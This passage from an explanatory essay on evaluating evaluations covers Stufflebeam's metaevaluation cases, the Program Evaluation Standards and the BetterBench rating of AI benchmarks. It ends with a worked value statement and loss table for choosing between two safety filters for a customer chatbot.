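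A critic can also find a value choice inside an ordinary statistic. Stufflebeam reanalysed a comparison of reading programmes and reached conclusions that strongly contradicted the original, because the result depended on which pupils were counted in the cost per pupil. Suppose one programme spends $500 on each of 20 weak readers and another spends $50 on each of a school's 400 pupils. The first costs ten times as much per pupil served, but its total cost is $10,000, while the second costs $20,000. An evaluator who reports only the cost per pupil served makes the more expensive programme look cheaper.

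Reviewers need protection from the people whose work they review. In New York, an independent foundation paid Stufflebeam and others to assess an evaluation of a computer-based teaching programme, so they could give unwelcome judgements without fear of losing the contract. When Stufflebeam worked for the board that oversees the US national school tests, he began without a written agreement, and the board refused to pay after the draft report offended it. A contract for reviewing a benchmark should therefore guarantee access to the individual answers and labels, payment whatever the verdict, and the right to publish.

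Stufflebeam chose these cases from his own experience, so they show what critics can find but not how often they find it. Designers may still defend a value assumption after a critic exposes it.

### Applying a published standard

Reviewers can also use published standards. Stufflebeam mostly used those of a North American committee on educational evaluation. Its *Program Evaluation Standards* contain 30 requirements in four groups, which cover whether an evaluation is useful, feasible, proper (fair to the people involved) and accurate. He scored an evaluation on six to ten points for each requirement and then gave it a grade such as "good" or "poor".

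The standards have no fixed weights. Stufflebeam advises reviewers to start by weighting all the requirements equally, then consult the people involved and change the weights if there is reason to. A US Army command in Europe decided that it didn't need the standards of propriety when reviewing how it assessed soldiers' educational needs. Stufflebeam notes that someone who knew more about the case might disagree.

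Stufflebeam made a value judgement of his own when he compared general approaches to evaluation. He failed any approach that fell short on even one of four requirements: serving people's needs, valid information, justified conclusions and impartial reporting. Suppose an approach scores 4 out of 4 on 29 requirements and 0 on impartial reporting. It averages 97% of the maximum but fails under his rule.

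The committee defined a standard as a principle commonly agreed to by the people whose work it will be used to judge. It wrote its standards for the United States and Canada and warned against adopting them uncritically elsewhere, partly because countries differ on matters such as freedom of information. This definition avoids much of the regress, since people who have agreed to a standard can't complain that a reviewer imposed it on them, but it gives the reviewer no authority over people who haven't agreed.

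*BetterBench* applies the same idea to AI. Reuel and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed more than 20 people and drew up 46 criteria, then used them to rate 24 benchmarks. A benchmark gets 15 points for each criterion it fully meets, 10 for each it partly meets, 5 where its designers only acknowledge the issue, and 0 otherwise. At least two reviewers scored each benchmark and agreed on the result. The widely used MMLU had the lowest average, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, averaged 11.0. Seventeen of the 24 provided no easy way to reproduce the original results, and 14 did not indicate how much the scores might vary by chance.

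The list also reflects the priorities of Reuel and colleagues, who define a good benchmark as one that is easy to interpret, clear about its purpose, and usable. They included only criteria that they and their interviewees agreed on and that benchmark designers can control. They left out whether a benchmark measures what it claims to, because judging that would take experts in each subject. All the criteria within a category count equally, so among the 14 design criteria, defining the quality being tested counts only as much as reporting the score from random guessing. A benchmark that met every design criterion except the definition would score 13.9 out of 15, well above the 10 they consider reasonably good, but it could fail under a rule like Stufflebeam's.

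Reuel and colleagues recognise that their rating is a kind of benchmark, and they filled in their own checklist. In the version they submitted for publication, they ticked the box for documenting value-related assumptions but left the space for an explanation blank. They do discuss other weaknesses, including the equal weights and the concern that requiring expert involvement might exclude researchers with less money and fewer connections.

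The checklist is still useful because people who disagree about harmlessness can agree that designers should publish working code and estimates of uncertainty. Many of the faults are easy to fix. Reuel and colleagues also publish the score for every criterion, so a reader who thinks a definition should be compulsory can apply that rule. They describe the rating as a minimum standard that can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular purpose. A regulator who treated a high rating as proof of validity would be ignoring this warning.

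### A value statement for the two filters

The company with the two filters could combine several of these remedies on one page. A tester might write:

> This test counts how many harmful requests a filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. It is meant for choosing a filter for our customer chatbot, not for deciding whether the chatbot's answers are safe. Two members of the security team followed company policy to decide which of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, and we did not consult customers. We treat all misses as equally bad and all wrongful blocks as equally bad, but we do not say how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one miss. We assume that real requests resemble our prompts, except that a smaller share may be harmful.

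The filters' errors come next, with 20 misses and 10 wrongful blocks for A, and 5 misses and 90 wrongful blocks for B. The table shows which option has the lowest expected loss for each value of *k*. The options include using no filter and blocking everything, so that readers with extreme values can find their answer too.

| Share of real requests that are harmful | No filter | Filter A | Filter B | Block everything |
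| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, as in the test | *k* below 0.13 | 0.13 to 5.3 | 5.3 to 162 | above 162 |
| 5% | below 0.26 | 0.26 to 11 | 11 to 342 | above 342 |
| 1% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 59 | 59 to 1,782 | above 1,782 |

The tester should also report the uncertainty in the boundary between A and B. With 1,000 prompts, the boundary's 95% confidence interval is about 3.1 to 13 in the top row, 6.6 to 28 in the middle row and 34 to 148 in the bottom row.

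Suppose the customer service department puts *k* at 4 and the security department puts it at 20. If logs show that 1% of requests are harmful, both departments should choose A, because both numbers are below 34, and they don't need to settle their disagreement. If 10% are harmful, security should choose B, but the test is too small to show which one customer service should choose. With ten times as many prompts and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to between 4.4 and 6.6, and customer service should then choose A. The extra testing would show that the departments' choices differ because they disagree about how bad a miss is, and the company's managers would have to settle that.

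Stating the assumption that every miss is equally bad might also lead a reader to ask what the misses were, which the table doesn't show. Suppose two of B's five misses were requests for help with a weapon and none of A's were. If each of those two is as bad as *w* ordinary misses, B's misses add up to 3 + 2*w*, compared with 20 for A. When *w* is above 8.5, A does better on misses as well as on wrongful blocks, so no value of *k* would make B the better filter.
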